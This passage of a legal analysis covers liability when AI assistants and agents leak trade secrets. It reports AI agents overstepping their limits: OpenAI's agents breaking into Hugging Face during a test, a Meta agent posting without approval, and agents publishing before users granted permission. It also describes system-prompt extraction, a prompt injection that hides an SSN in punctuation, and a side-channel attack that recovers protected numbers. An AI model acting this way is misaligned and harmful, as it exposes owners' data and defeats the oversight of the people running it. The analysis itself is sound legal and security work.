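*Cox* is a copyright decision and doesn't bind courts in trade secret cases. Under the DTSA, anyone who discloses or uses a secret with the necessary knowledge is directly liable, so the coatings maker doesn't have to prove that the developer wanted its model to leak secrets. A warning letter can be decisive because it can give the developer that knowledge, though under *Cox* such a letter is nearly useless for establishing secondary copyright liability.

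The coatings maker also doesn't have to choose between the developer and the engineer. Disclosure means passing information to someone who doesn't have it. The engineer didn't know the temperatures and proportions before asking, so the engineer acquired them through someone else's disclosure.

The developer could reply that when a burglar opens a filing cabinet, the cabinet's owner hasn't disclosed what is inside. That seems right for a user who defeats the service's safeguards, but not for one who asks an ordinary question, because the company sells the service to answer questions. The engineer's request for the rest of the sheet also counts as ordinary, since it did not get round any safeguard. The engineer is much less innocent than a user who asks an ordinary question, but the company still made the disclosure.

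### When is prompting an improper means?

A user who sets out to extract a secret may be liable for acquiring it, even if they never use it, if prompting counts as improper means. The DTSA's list of improper means includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breaching or inducing a breach of a duty of secrecy, and electronic espionage.

The rule against inducing a breach of secrecy is hard to apply to someone who prompts a model, because a model is not a person and owes nobody a duty of secrecy. Even asking a person for information does not always count as inducement. *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that the judge who dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI found that asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging theft.

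The list of improper means is not complete, and lawful conduct can still be improper. In *du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers flew over a chemical plant under construction and took pictures that could reveal a secret process. A federal appeals court held that this could be improper means, even if the flight itself broke no law. The court did not think du Pont should have to put a roof over an unfinished plant to keep its secret.

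The closest precedent for prompting is *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a dispute between companies that provide life insurance quotes. Anyone could get individual quotes free from Compulife's website. The defendants hired a hacker whose program requested more than 43 million of them in four days, enough to copy part of Compulife's database. The trial judge found no misappropriation because every quote was public. The US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit disagreed, reasoning that Compulife had given the public permission to collect as many quotes as a human could, but a program can collect far more. It sent the case back to the trial court, which found for Compulife on the trade secret claim, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld that finding in 2024.

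Under *Compulife*, typing a few questions into a public chatbot is probably not improper, but using software to submit thousands in search of memorized documents may well be. The case is also relevant to distillation, which Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* describes as using a large volume of a model's answers to train a competing model. But Compulife both owned the secret and ran the website. In the invented example, the software firm invites the public to ask its assistant questions but has no right to give away the coatings maker's process.

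OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for medical professionals, sought a ruling on prompting itself when it sued Pathway Medical in a Massachusetts federal court in February 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway, a Canadian competitor, impersonated a medical provider in Florida to get access, then sent dozens of prompts meant to make the tool reveal how it worked. The main target was allegedly the system prompt, which OpenEvidence considered one of its most valuable secrets. Pathway answered that it had obtained nothing and had only done normal competitive benchmarking, according to Beck Reed Riden's *ChatGPT 5 and the Next Frontier in Trade Secret Law*.

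The false identity was probably the easiest part of the claim, because the DTSA lists misrepresentation as an improper means. It is less certain that a misleading prompt counts as misrepresentation if only software processes it. Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, a person can commit fraud by making a false representation to a machine. The DTSA has no such provision, but a court could treat a determined attempt to trick a model as electronic espionage.

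OpenEvidence also had to show that its system prompt was a secret. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asked whether details that a model freely gives out can still qualify as secret. Chambers and Partners' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) also notes that users might get proprietary information "just by asking for it". It compares system prompts with the source code of ordinary software, which can stay secret after the program goes on sale because it is hard to work out from the finished product. On that comparison, a prompt that the model recites on request is readily ascertainable, but one that comes out only after a long effort to get round filters is probably not, particularly if the terms of use forbid the attempt.

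The courts never decided any of this. OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025, after another competitor, Doximity, had bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). OpenEvidence was already suing Doximity over similar conduct. It later dropped the trade secret claim in that case too and relied on computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment (何, *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解*, 2026). In January 2026 the judge allowed both companies' claims to continue, and the companies settled that October (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026).

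A contract claim is often simpler than a trade secret claim, since the company that runs the service only has to show that the user broke the terms of use. But the claim belongs to that company. The coatings maker has no contract with the assistant's users, so it would still have to rely on trade secret law.

### Using a secret received by chance

A user can also come across a secret without looking for it. Lord Goff gave a well-known English law example in the House of Lords in 1988, in the *Spycatcher* litigation over a former intelligence officer's memoirs. He imagined an electric fan blowing an obviously confidential document out of a window into a crowded street. A passer-by who picks it up and sees what it is owes its owner a duty of confidence, although the two have never dealt with each other.

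American law reaches much the same result based on what the user knew. Once the first answer had named a competitor and included the word "confidential", the engineer had reason to suspect a leak. An engineer who stopped there and told the company's lawyers would almost certainly not be liable. But this engineer tried to get the secret by asking for the rest, which is the kind of active conduct that the xAI ruling requires for acquisition.

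The coatings maker would have an even better claim over the trial batch, because to prove unlawful use it only needs to show that the rival used the figures with reason to know they came through someone who owed a duty of secrecy. To prove unlawful acquisition, it must show that somebody used improper means, and the contractor's accidental upload may not qualify.

The engineer has two defences that a person who finds a paper document would not have. One is that the engineer may have thought the sheet was fictional, because chatbots invent things. This might excuse someone who read the answer and ignored it, but it is hard to reconcile with spending money on a trial batch. The other is that anything a public chatbot can produce must already be public. Many users probably believe this, and a court might accept it for an answer that gave no sign of where it came from, but it is much less convincing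 for the process sheet.

### Employees who paste secrets into a chatbot

When an employee pastes company files into a chatbot, the user makes the first disclosure. In the best-known incident, Samsung engineers uploaded proprietary source code to ChatGPT in 2023 to check it for errors. Samsung then banned staff from using the tool (Troutman Pepper Locke, *Is Your AI Tool Quietly Destroying Your Trade Secrets?*, 2026).

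An employee who types an employer's secret into a prompt may breach an employment contract or a separate confidentiality agreement, and can be fired. The employee may also be liable for misappropriation under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), which prohibits a person with a duty of secrecy from disclosing a trade secret without the owner's express or implied consent, even if the person didn't wish to harm the employer. But if managers supplied the tool, or knew that staff were using it and did nothing, the employee can argue that the company consented.

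Employers can sometimes recover their losses from a careless employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords held that a lorry driver had to reimburse his employer for the cost of an accident. But employees can seldom pay for the loss of a valuable secret, and suing them over honest mistakes discourages staff from reporting later ones. A lawsuit is more likely when the employee keeps the information. Troutman Pepper Locke describes a Connecticut case, *West Technology Group v. Sundstrom*, in which a company sued a former salesperson who had recorded confidential meetings with an AI transcription tool and still had access to the information after being dismissed.

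Whether the information is still a trade secret usually matters more to the employer than who disclosed it. The US Supreme Court said in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner loses a trade secret by disclosing it to people who have no obligation to keep it confidential. In *Trinidad v. OpenAI* (2026), a California federal court applied similar reasoning to a chatbot. The plaintiff, who represented herself, had developed her alleged secrets through ChatGPT. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, the court dismissed her claim under the Defend Trade Secrets Act because she had voluntarily disclosed the information to OpenAI and so could not show that she had kept it secret.

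Lawyers also cite *United States v. Heppner*, decided in New York in February 2026. The court held that attorney-client privilege did not cover documents that a party had prepared with Claude and later shared with a lawyer, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy lets the company share users' data with some third parties. National Law Review's *The AI Knows Too Much* (2026) predicts that courts will extend this reasoning to trade secrets. It also argues that the employee's intent is largely irrelevant, and that an engineer who debugs code with an unapproved tool creates the same legal problem as a deliberate thief.

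Companies have a stronger defense than that suggests. Trinidad made the disclosure herself, while an employee who ignores company policy discloses the secret without the owner's permission. A company can have taken reasonable measures to protect a secret even if one employee disobeyed them. *Heppner* was about privilege, which has its own rules on confidentiality. The text may also have stayed on the provider's servers, in which case others in the trade still don't know the secret.

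The provider's terms also matter. Companies routinely store secrets on other firms' cloud servers without losing their secret status, because the contracts require confidentiality. A business account is similar if its terms bar the provider from training on inputs. A personal account whose terms allow human review and training is much riskier, and it is the kind an employee is likely to use without permission.

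A company with no policy on AI tools is in the weakest position, particularly if its managers know that staff use them. National Law Review notes that courts assess a company's protective measures as they stood when the alleged misappropriation occurred, so a policy written after the leak does not help. It recommends a written policy, training, a review of vendors' terms, and software that blocks sensitive uploads to unapproved services.

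If the provider trains on an employee's conversation and a later model repeats the secret to a stranger, there are two disclosures. The employee is responsible for the first, to the provider, and the provider may be responsible for the second, depending on what it knew by then. The provider will probably point out that its terms require users to promise that they have the right to submit what they type. That promise may give the provider a claim against the employee, but it doesn't bind an employer who never agreed to it.

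### Agents that act with little direction

An AI agent can take dozens of steps after a single instruction, so the person who gave the instruction may not know what it did. On August 4, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and much of the western United States, considered who is acting in such a case.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional agent that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. In March 2026, a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop, but the Ninth Circuit overturned the order. Judge Smith (2026) wrote for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that the law is about access by a person and that the agent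 is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On these facts, the person accessing Amazon's computers was the user.

This conclusion depended on how the product works. Comet runs on the user's computer. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site but never contact Amazon's servers. If the agent ran on Perplexity's servers instead, Perplexity might be the one accessing Amazon, even if the user typed the same request and got the same result. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their systems and the websites their agents visit. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, considers the ruling right both legally and technically. Looking at whose computer connects to the site is workable for a hacking law, which is about entering computers, but it would be a poor guide to who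 discloses a secret.

The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, or whether a company with more control over its agent might be the one gaining access. It also interpreted any ambiguity in the hacking law in Perplexity's favour because that law is mainly a criminal statute.

The Ninth Circuit also did not decide whether the access was authorized. JOLT Digest explains that the trial judge had distinguished the user's consent from Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit was concerned that Amazon's interpretation could make users accomplices to a crime, but under the court's own interpretation, users are the ones who access the site. If a website's objection makes an agent's visit unauthorized, the user who sent the agent could be the main offender. Most users could at least say they didn't intend any unauthorized access.

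Sometimes there is no outside user. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during one of the company's own tests. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, reports a general view that this probably did not violate the hacking law, partly because no human decided to break in. A rule that only people can access a computer may leave nobody liable under that law. Other laws may still apply. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

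An outsider can also take over someone else's agent through prompt injection. If the agent then sends its user's files to the attacker, it makes little sense to say the user disclosed them. The attacker is the obvious person to hold responsible for acquiring the files, but the files' owner may also blame the company that left the agent open to a known kind of attack.

Suppose the rival's engineer had told an AI agent to find the best way to cure the coating, and the agent had tricked another company's assistant into giving it the process sheet. The engineer chose the goal and the agent's developer built the system, but neither chose the trick. Employers are liable for what their staff do, but software is not an employee, and the Ninth Circuit noted that there is little or no case law on responsibility for AI agents. The coatings maker would do better to sue over the use of the figures, because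 agents often keep a record of their steps, and an engineer who has read that record will find it hard to deny knowing where the figures came from.

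## When does the company that deploys the model answer for a leak?

A company that connects an assistant to confidential files is often the easiest party to sue when the assistant discloses them. The company chose to give the model the files, and it has often promised their owner that it would keep them confidential. A developer whose crawler picked up a document, by contrast, can say that it never knew the document existed.

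The software firm in the invented example is harder to sue because it never had the process sheet in its files and never dealt with the coatings maker. Its position is close to the developer's. Suppose instead that the coatings maker gives the sheet to an engineering consultancy under a nondisclosure agreement. The consultancy saves it in a folder that its assistant can search, and instructs the model in the system prompt never to reveal one client's information to another. The rival manufacturer is also a client, and the assistant includes the sheet's oven temperatures in a report for it.

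### What the owner has to prove

The coatings maker could sue the consultancy for misappropriation, but a claim for breach of contract is usually simpler. The coatings maker would have to show a valid agreement, a breach and a loss. If the consultancy promised without qualification not to disclose the sheet, it broke the promise when the report went out, even if it had been careful. Many nondisclosure agreements require only reasonable care, and under those the coatings maker also has to show that the consultancy was careless.

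English law allows a claim for breach of confidence even without a contract. Under *Coco v A.N. Clark* (1969), the information must be confidential, the defendant must have received it in circumstances that imply a duty to keep it confidential, and the defendant must have used or disclosed it without permission. The misuse need not be deliberate. In *Seager v Copydex* (1967), the Court of Appeal held a company liable for making a carpet grip similar to one an inventor had described during failed negotiations, even though the company honestly believed the idea was its own. In most American states, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act displaces claims of this kind when the information is a trade secret, but not contract claims.

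Lawyers, accountants and doctors also have professional duties of confidentiality. In *Bolkiah v KPMG* (1999), KPMG had set up an information barrier between staff who had worked for a former client and staff working against that client's interests. The House of Lords found the barrier inadequate and held that KPMG had a duty to keep the information confidential, so taking reasonable steps was not enough. A line in a system prompt is a much weaker barrier than KPMG's. The American Bar Association (ABA)'s model rules are more lenient and require "reasonable efforts" to prevent disclosure. Under the ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), lawyers also need a client's informed consent before putting the client's information into an AI tool that learns from its inputs. A regulator can discipline a professional even if the client lost nothing.

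Negligence matters most to people who have no contract with the deployer, such as a patient whose records a hospital's contractor leaks. The claimant must prove a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and a loss that the failure caused. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, which is what a leaked trade secret usually causes. To decide what care was reasonable, some of them use Judge Learned Hand's formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose cost B was less than the probability of harm P times the size of the loss L:

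B < P × L

If an assistant has a 2% chance each year of leaking a secret worth $5 million, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. A company that declined to spend $20,000 a year on a system that would have prevented the leak was negligent by this test.

### How often models disclose what is in their context

Current evidence suggests that telling a model to keep a secret is a weak precaution. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, mostly from 2025, on 125 simulated office tasks in which an agent searched emails, chats and meeting transcripts and then wrote to someone. Each search turned up four items the recipient needed and four the recipient should not see. Depending on the model, the agent disclosed at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information reduced its rate only from 27.8% to 21.3%, and it also left out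 more of what the recipient needed. When the simulated user listed relevant sources without checking them for sensitive material, the rate nearly doubled.

A deployer can't rely on a good score from someone else's test. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes in which three unnamed models each attempted 12 ordinary office tasks, with no attacker. In one task, a pushy customer with a delayed laptop order asked for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent was not allowed to give. Two of the models handled the order correctly in all of Singapore's runs, but none of those runs met all the safety criteria. Across the institutes' test sets, the models were both fully correct and fully safe in only 15% to 58% of runs. One model had no safety failures in 60 of Singapore's runs,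 yet it was fully safe only 60% of the time on the six Korean tasks.

An agent that can publish its work is riskier still. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) describes an experiment by the data security company Cyberhaven, in which agents prepared and published a product report using internal files. The agents made confidential information public in 87 of 100 runs, although the files had confidentiality labels. In 54 runs, the agent published before the simulated user had answered its request for permission. Cyberhaven sells protection against such leaks, and it tested only one task, in which the simulated user told the agents to use their own judgment. The 87% rate is therefore weak evidence of how often real deployments leak.

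### Leaks that nobody can see in the text

Two other studies tested whether a secret affects a model's writing even when the model never states it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (May 2026), Holtzman and West gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the same model then saw two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one written with a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers also had the model guess the word without being given options, with up to 20 tries per story.

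| Model | Correct picks when told not to reveal the word | Correct picks when told to avoid all associations | Stories whose word the model named, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 |
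| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 |

No story contained the secret word, but when the secret was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about a stringed instrument and its bow. The stronger instruction made most models avoid subjects related to the word so much that the reader usually picked the wrong story. This avoidance also reveals information, because someone who reversed GPT-5.4's picks would be right 91% of the time.

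Each model's score comes from about 420 comparisons, but these pair up only 15 words, so the exact percentages are less certain than they would be with 420 independent comparisons. Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret, and most models leaked little in formal essays. A consultancy's report is more like an essay than a story. The study is good evidence that an instruction doesn't stop a secret from influencing the rest of a model's output, but weak evidence that a reader could recover a process sheet from that influence.

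Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, recovered exact secrets. They put a random number in the context of eight commercial models with an instruction never to reveal it. All eight refused to give the number in 160 direct requests. The researchers then made harmless requests, such as asking for a list of four-digit numbers, and trained a small model to infer the secret from the answers. It recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, where a guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, it recovered 82% from Opus and 44% from Gemini. Two smaller models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, revealed nothing measurable about secrets of four digits or more.

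Fairoze and colleagues think this happens because a model avoids the number it is protecting. If the model writes many lists of two-digit numbers and 47 never appears, 47 is probably the secret. More emphatic instructions can make the avoidance stronger. With Opus, the attack did no better than guessing when the prompt had a one-line instruction, but it recovered 64% of digits when the prompt had a long confidentiality policy.

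The attack works only if the attacker knows how long the secret is and trains on the same model or a similar one, and if the deployer has told the model which value to protect. Open-ended requests revealed almost nothing. An oven temperature has three digits, so a determined rival might in principle recover one from the consultancy's assistant, but recovering a whole process sheet is far beyond what the study showed.

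The researchers also used prompt injection to make a personal assistant encode a nine-digit Social Security number in exclamation marks. They recovered the full number in 52 of 70 trials with Opus and 29 of 70 with Gemini. A filter that searches outgoing text for the number would miss a message that contains only punctuation.

### Incidents at Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's files and email, shows employees only what they already have permission to open. John (2026) explains in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, written for *Fortune*, that many employees can open far more than anyone intended, through old group permissions and sites shared with the whole company. Few people used to spend hours looking for such files, but an assistant finds them at once. Microsoft says this kind of oversharing is one of the most common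 risks of adopting Copilot. The chief technology officer of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, told John that agents had in many cases revealed material information to employees who should not have had access.

In February 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that an error had let Copilot summarize emails labelled confidential, despite settings meant to block this. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, Microsoft said the emails were in users' own draft and sent folders and that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see.

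In March 2026, Mann reported in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* that an agent at Meta had acted without approval, which led to the exposure of sensitive company and user data to employees who were not authorized to see it. Meta confirmed the incident. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an employee had used the agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum, and the agent posted an answer without permission. Acting on its flawed advice exposed the data for more than two hours. A person made the final change, so Meta could hardly blame the agent alone.

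### Can a deployer say the leak was unforeseeable?

Foreseeability matters mainly in negligence. A company that breaks an unqualified promise of secrecy cannot defend itself by arguing that the leak was unforeseeable, although under *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854) foreseeability limits which losses a party can recover for breach of contract.

Negligence requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happens. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy suffered burns when a lamp fell in and exploded. The House of Lords held the employer liable because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Similarly, a consultancy can foresee that an assistant with access to the process sheet may repeat it, even if the consultancy can't predict which question will prompt the disclosure.

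A deployer that relied only on instructing the model to protect information will struggle to argue that an ordinary leak was unforeseeable, because companies have had warning of such leaks for some time. Holtzman and West cite a 2024 study by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models revealed private information 39–57% of the time despite instructions to protect it. In a November 2026 survey of 400 security managers, commissioned by the security company BlackFog, 47% reported that AI tools had exposed sensitive data (Mitchell, 2026, *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data*).

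The defence is much stronger for a number recovered from patterns in harmless lists. Courts judge care by what people knew at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), a hospital was not negligent when disinfectant seeped into anaesthetic through invisible cracks in glass ampoules, because nobody knew of that danger in 1947. A small company could reasonably make the same argument about such a leak if it happened before Fairoze and colleagues published their results. The argument will become less convincing as the research becomes better known, especially for banks and hospitals that employ security specialists.

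The best precaution is to keep the document out of the model's context. If the consultancy's system checks which client a report is for before it searches, and retrieves only that client's files, no prompt can make the model repeat the process sheet from another client's folder. Vinti and Choy argue that the reasonable measures a company must take to protect its trade secrets now include controlling what AI systems may retrieve, combine and transmit. The Copilot error shows that a careful deployer can still leak a secret. If a company had set the block correctly and had no reason to doubt it, but its vendor's mistake let a secret out, the company would have a good defense to a negligence claim, though it might still be liable under an unqualified contract.

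### Fine-tuning on client files

A consultancy that fine-tunes a model on its clients' files has itself put their secrets into the weights. It can't claim, as a developer might about a web crawl, that it didn't know what was in the training data. Small private collections that a model trains on repeatedly are also among the data it is most likely to memorize.

Training a model on a client's confidential information may breach a nondisclosure agreement even if nothing leaks. These agreements usually allow the recipient to use the information only for a stated purpose, such as designing the client's ovens. Improving an assistant that serves other clients is a different purpose. A broad permission to use client data "to improve our services" might cover the training, but a court could reasonably doubt that a client who shared a secret process had agreed to let competitors use a model trained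 on it.

Fine-tuning also removes the best precaution, which is to check each user's permissions before opening a file. A retrieval system can do this, but everyone who uses the fine-tuned model uses the same weights. The consultancy could instead train an adapter for each client. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, and the system would load each one only for its client's work. This keeps a client's secrets from other clients, but not from the client's own junior staff.

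Law Bulletin Media (2025) asks what "reasonable measures" can mean for a company that trains a public-facing model on its own internal data but can't explain why the model gave a particular answer. That difficulty seems to be a reason to keep secrets out of such models rather than an excuse for a leak, because a company can know what it trained a model on without understanding the model's internal workings.

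### Who pays under the providers' contracts

A deployer that has to compensate someone may recover the money through an indemnity, which is one party's promise to cover another's liability to third parties. Large providers offer their business customers indemnities for some claims about outputs. The table compares the standard terms three of them published in 2025. Providers revise these terms often, and large customers negotiate their own.

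| Provider | Claims covered | Trade secrets | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | That the service or its output infringes an "intellectual property right" | Not mentioned expressly | The customer "knew or should have known" the output was infringing, ignored safety features, changed the output, or had no right to use its inputs or fine-tuning files |
| Anthropic | That paid use of the service, or its output, violates an "intellectual property right" | Not mentioned expressly | The customer supplied the data at issue, changed the output, combined it with other content, or should have known that its use violated someone's rights |
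| Google Cloud | That unmodified output from certain services infringes "Intellectual Property Rights" | Included in Google's definition of the term | The customer should have known the output was likely infringing, got round filters, or kept using the output after a complaint |

An OpenAI or Anthropic customer would argue that trade secrets are intellectual property, which is how American lawyers usually treat them. The argument is weaker in Europe, where the recitals of the Trade Secrets Directive state that the directive creates no exclusive right in the information.

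Even if an indemnity covers trade secrets, it may not pay when the deployer needs it. A deployer is usually liable for disclosing a trade secret only if it knew or should have known of the wrong, and all three indemnities exclude claims where the deployer had much the same knowledge. In the original example, the software firm is probably not liable before the June letter. If it keeps serving the sheet after the letter, it probably becomes liable and loses its indemnity at about the same time. The indemnity would therefore be useful mostly for paying lawyers to defeat weak claims.

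The consultancy would do worse, because the process sheet came from its own files. The three providers' terms exclude claims arising from the customer's own data and generally require the customer to indemnify the provider for them. Companies often exempt breaches of confidentiality from liability caps, so the consultancy's contract with the coatings maker may make it liable without limit, in which case it would bear the whole loss. It could reduce its exposure by negotiating a cap with its clients or buying insurance that doesn't exclude AI.

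### *Moffatt v Air Canada*

A deployer can't avoid liability by blaming the chatbot. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

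In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, calling it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot. It awarded the passenger, Jake Moffatt, C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

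This was a small-claims decision that binds no other court, and it concerned a false statement that a customer relied on, not a leak. Liability also depended on carelessness, so the decision doesn't make companies strictly liable for whatever their chatbots say. Its reasoning on responsibility still applies to leaks, so if the consultancy's assistant sends the rival a report, the consultancy counts as having sent it.

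### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) divides duties between "providers", which develop an AI system or model and put it on the market under their own name, and "deployers", which use a system in their work. These terms don't match ordinary usage. In the original example, the developer is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the system built on it, and the rival manufacturer whose engineer asked the question is the deployer.

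Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. These duties don't expressly require providers to keep trade secrets out of the weights. Most of the deployer's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An assistant for coatings engineers would not normally be high-risk. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 under the Act, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases to December 2027 at the latest.

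A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. Fine-tuning a general-purpose model on client files will rarely make a company the provider of a new model, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company as a new provider only if its modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

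The Act gives the owner of a leaked secret no right to compensation, and the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. A breach of the Act may still help prove negligence under national law. If the leaked files contain personal data, the people they describe have a stronger claim under the General Data Protection Regulation. If they show that an infringement harmed them, the company that controls the data must compensate them unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible.

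## Do the laws that protect internet intermediaries cover model outputs?

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 makes it hard to sue a website over what its users post. If it also covers model outputs, the developer in the invented example could probably keep serving the process sheet after the June letter without liability under federal trade secret law. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026) called the treatment of generative AI features "an issue of first impression", meaning courts have yet to settle it.

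### What Section 230 protects

Congress was reacting to a 1995 New York ruling against Prodigy, an early online service. As the Ninth Circuit recounted in *Batzel v. Cremers* (2003), the New York court held Prodigy responsible for libellous statements on its bulletin board because Prodigy moderated the board. Under that reasoning, a service that removed nothing would have been less exposed to liability.

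The U.S. Code's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* therefore says that the law may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit (2009), in *FTC v. Accusearch*, split the defence into three requirements:

1. The defendant provides or uses an "interactive computer service".
2. The claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information.
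3. "Another information content provider" provided that information.

A chatbot easily meets the first requirement, which covers any service that gives multiple users access to a server. The coatings maker's claim that the developer disclosed the sheet probably meets the second, because publishers show text to the public. A claim that the developer acquired or used the sheet by training on it probably doesn't, because that claim would be the same even if no user ever saw an answer. The disclosure claim matters most, however, because acquisition and use are hard to prove against a developer.

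Most of the dispute is over the third requirement. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Several parties can be responsible for the same text, and a company that is partly responsible loses the defence for it. In the Ninth Circuit, a website is responsible if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The leading case, *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), gives the example of a user who writes that a named person "did not steal the artwork". The website keeps its protection if it corrects the user's spelling, but loses it if it deletes the word "not".

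Where the defence applies, a company doesn't lose it by receiving a warning letter. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held AOL immune even though the victim of a hoax had told the company that the posts about him were false. A letter that is decisive under trade secret law could therefore have no effect on the company's liability.

### Whose words are a chatbot's answers?

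The simplest argument against protection is that no third party wrote the model's answer. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, said in 2023 that it "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates unlawful content (Brown, 2026, *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*). The law professor Jess Miers told Brown that chatbots express their developers' editorial choices, which makes the developers at least partial creators. Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for content it partly created.

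Miers had earlier taken the other side for Chamber of Progress, an industry group. According to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, Miers argued at the time that a model's output depends entirely on what the user asks for. The statute offers some support for this. It protects makers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or "translate" it, so Congress evidently expected protected services to do more than pass text along. But that definition only helps a company meet the first requirement, and it still has to show that the information came from someone else.

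The user is sometimes the source of the information, as when a person tells a chatbot to write that a neighbour is a thief. The rival's engineer, however, asked about curing a coating and supplied none of the figures in the answer.

Brown also considers whether the chatbot itself could be the other "information content provider". The law professor Eugene Volokh objected in 2023 that immunity would then leave a libelled person with nobody to sue. The statute also refers to a "person or entity", and software is hard to describe as either. Air Canada's similar argument about its chatbot failed.

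The software firm has a better argument than the developer, because it can say that the developer's model created the answer. In *Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998), the court held AOL immune from a libel claim over a gossip column that AOL had paid for and had the right to edit. A firm that buys answers through an API and displays them unchanged is in a somewhat similar position. Its argument is weaker if its own system prompt, retrieved files or fine-tuning shaped the answer. If a court accepted the argument, the developer could be liable for an answer while the firm that delivered it was not.

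### *Bouck v. Meta* and other rulings

The closest ruling, *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, concerns advertisements. The plaintiffs lost money in a scheme to inflate the price of a Chinese penny stock, after clicking on Facebook and Instagram ads in which well-known business figures appeared to offer investment tips. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) describes three Meta tools at issue. Two mainly selected, arranged and recombined an advertiser's material. The third, Advantage+ Creative, used generative AI to produce new text and images.

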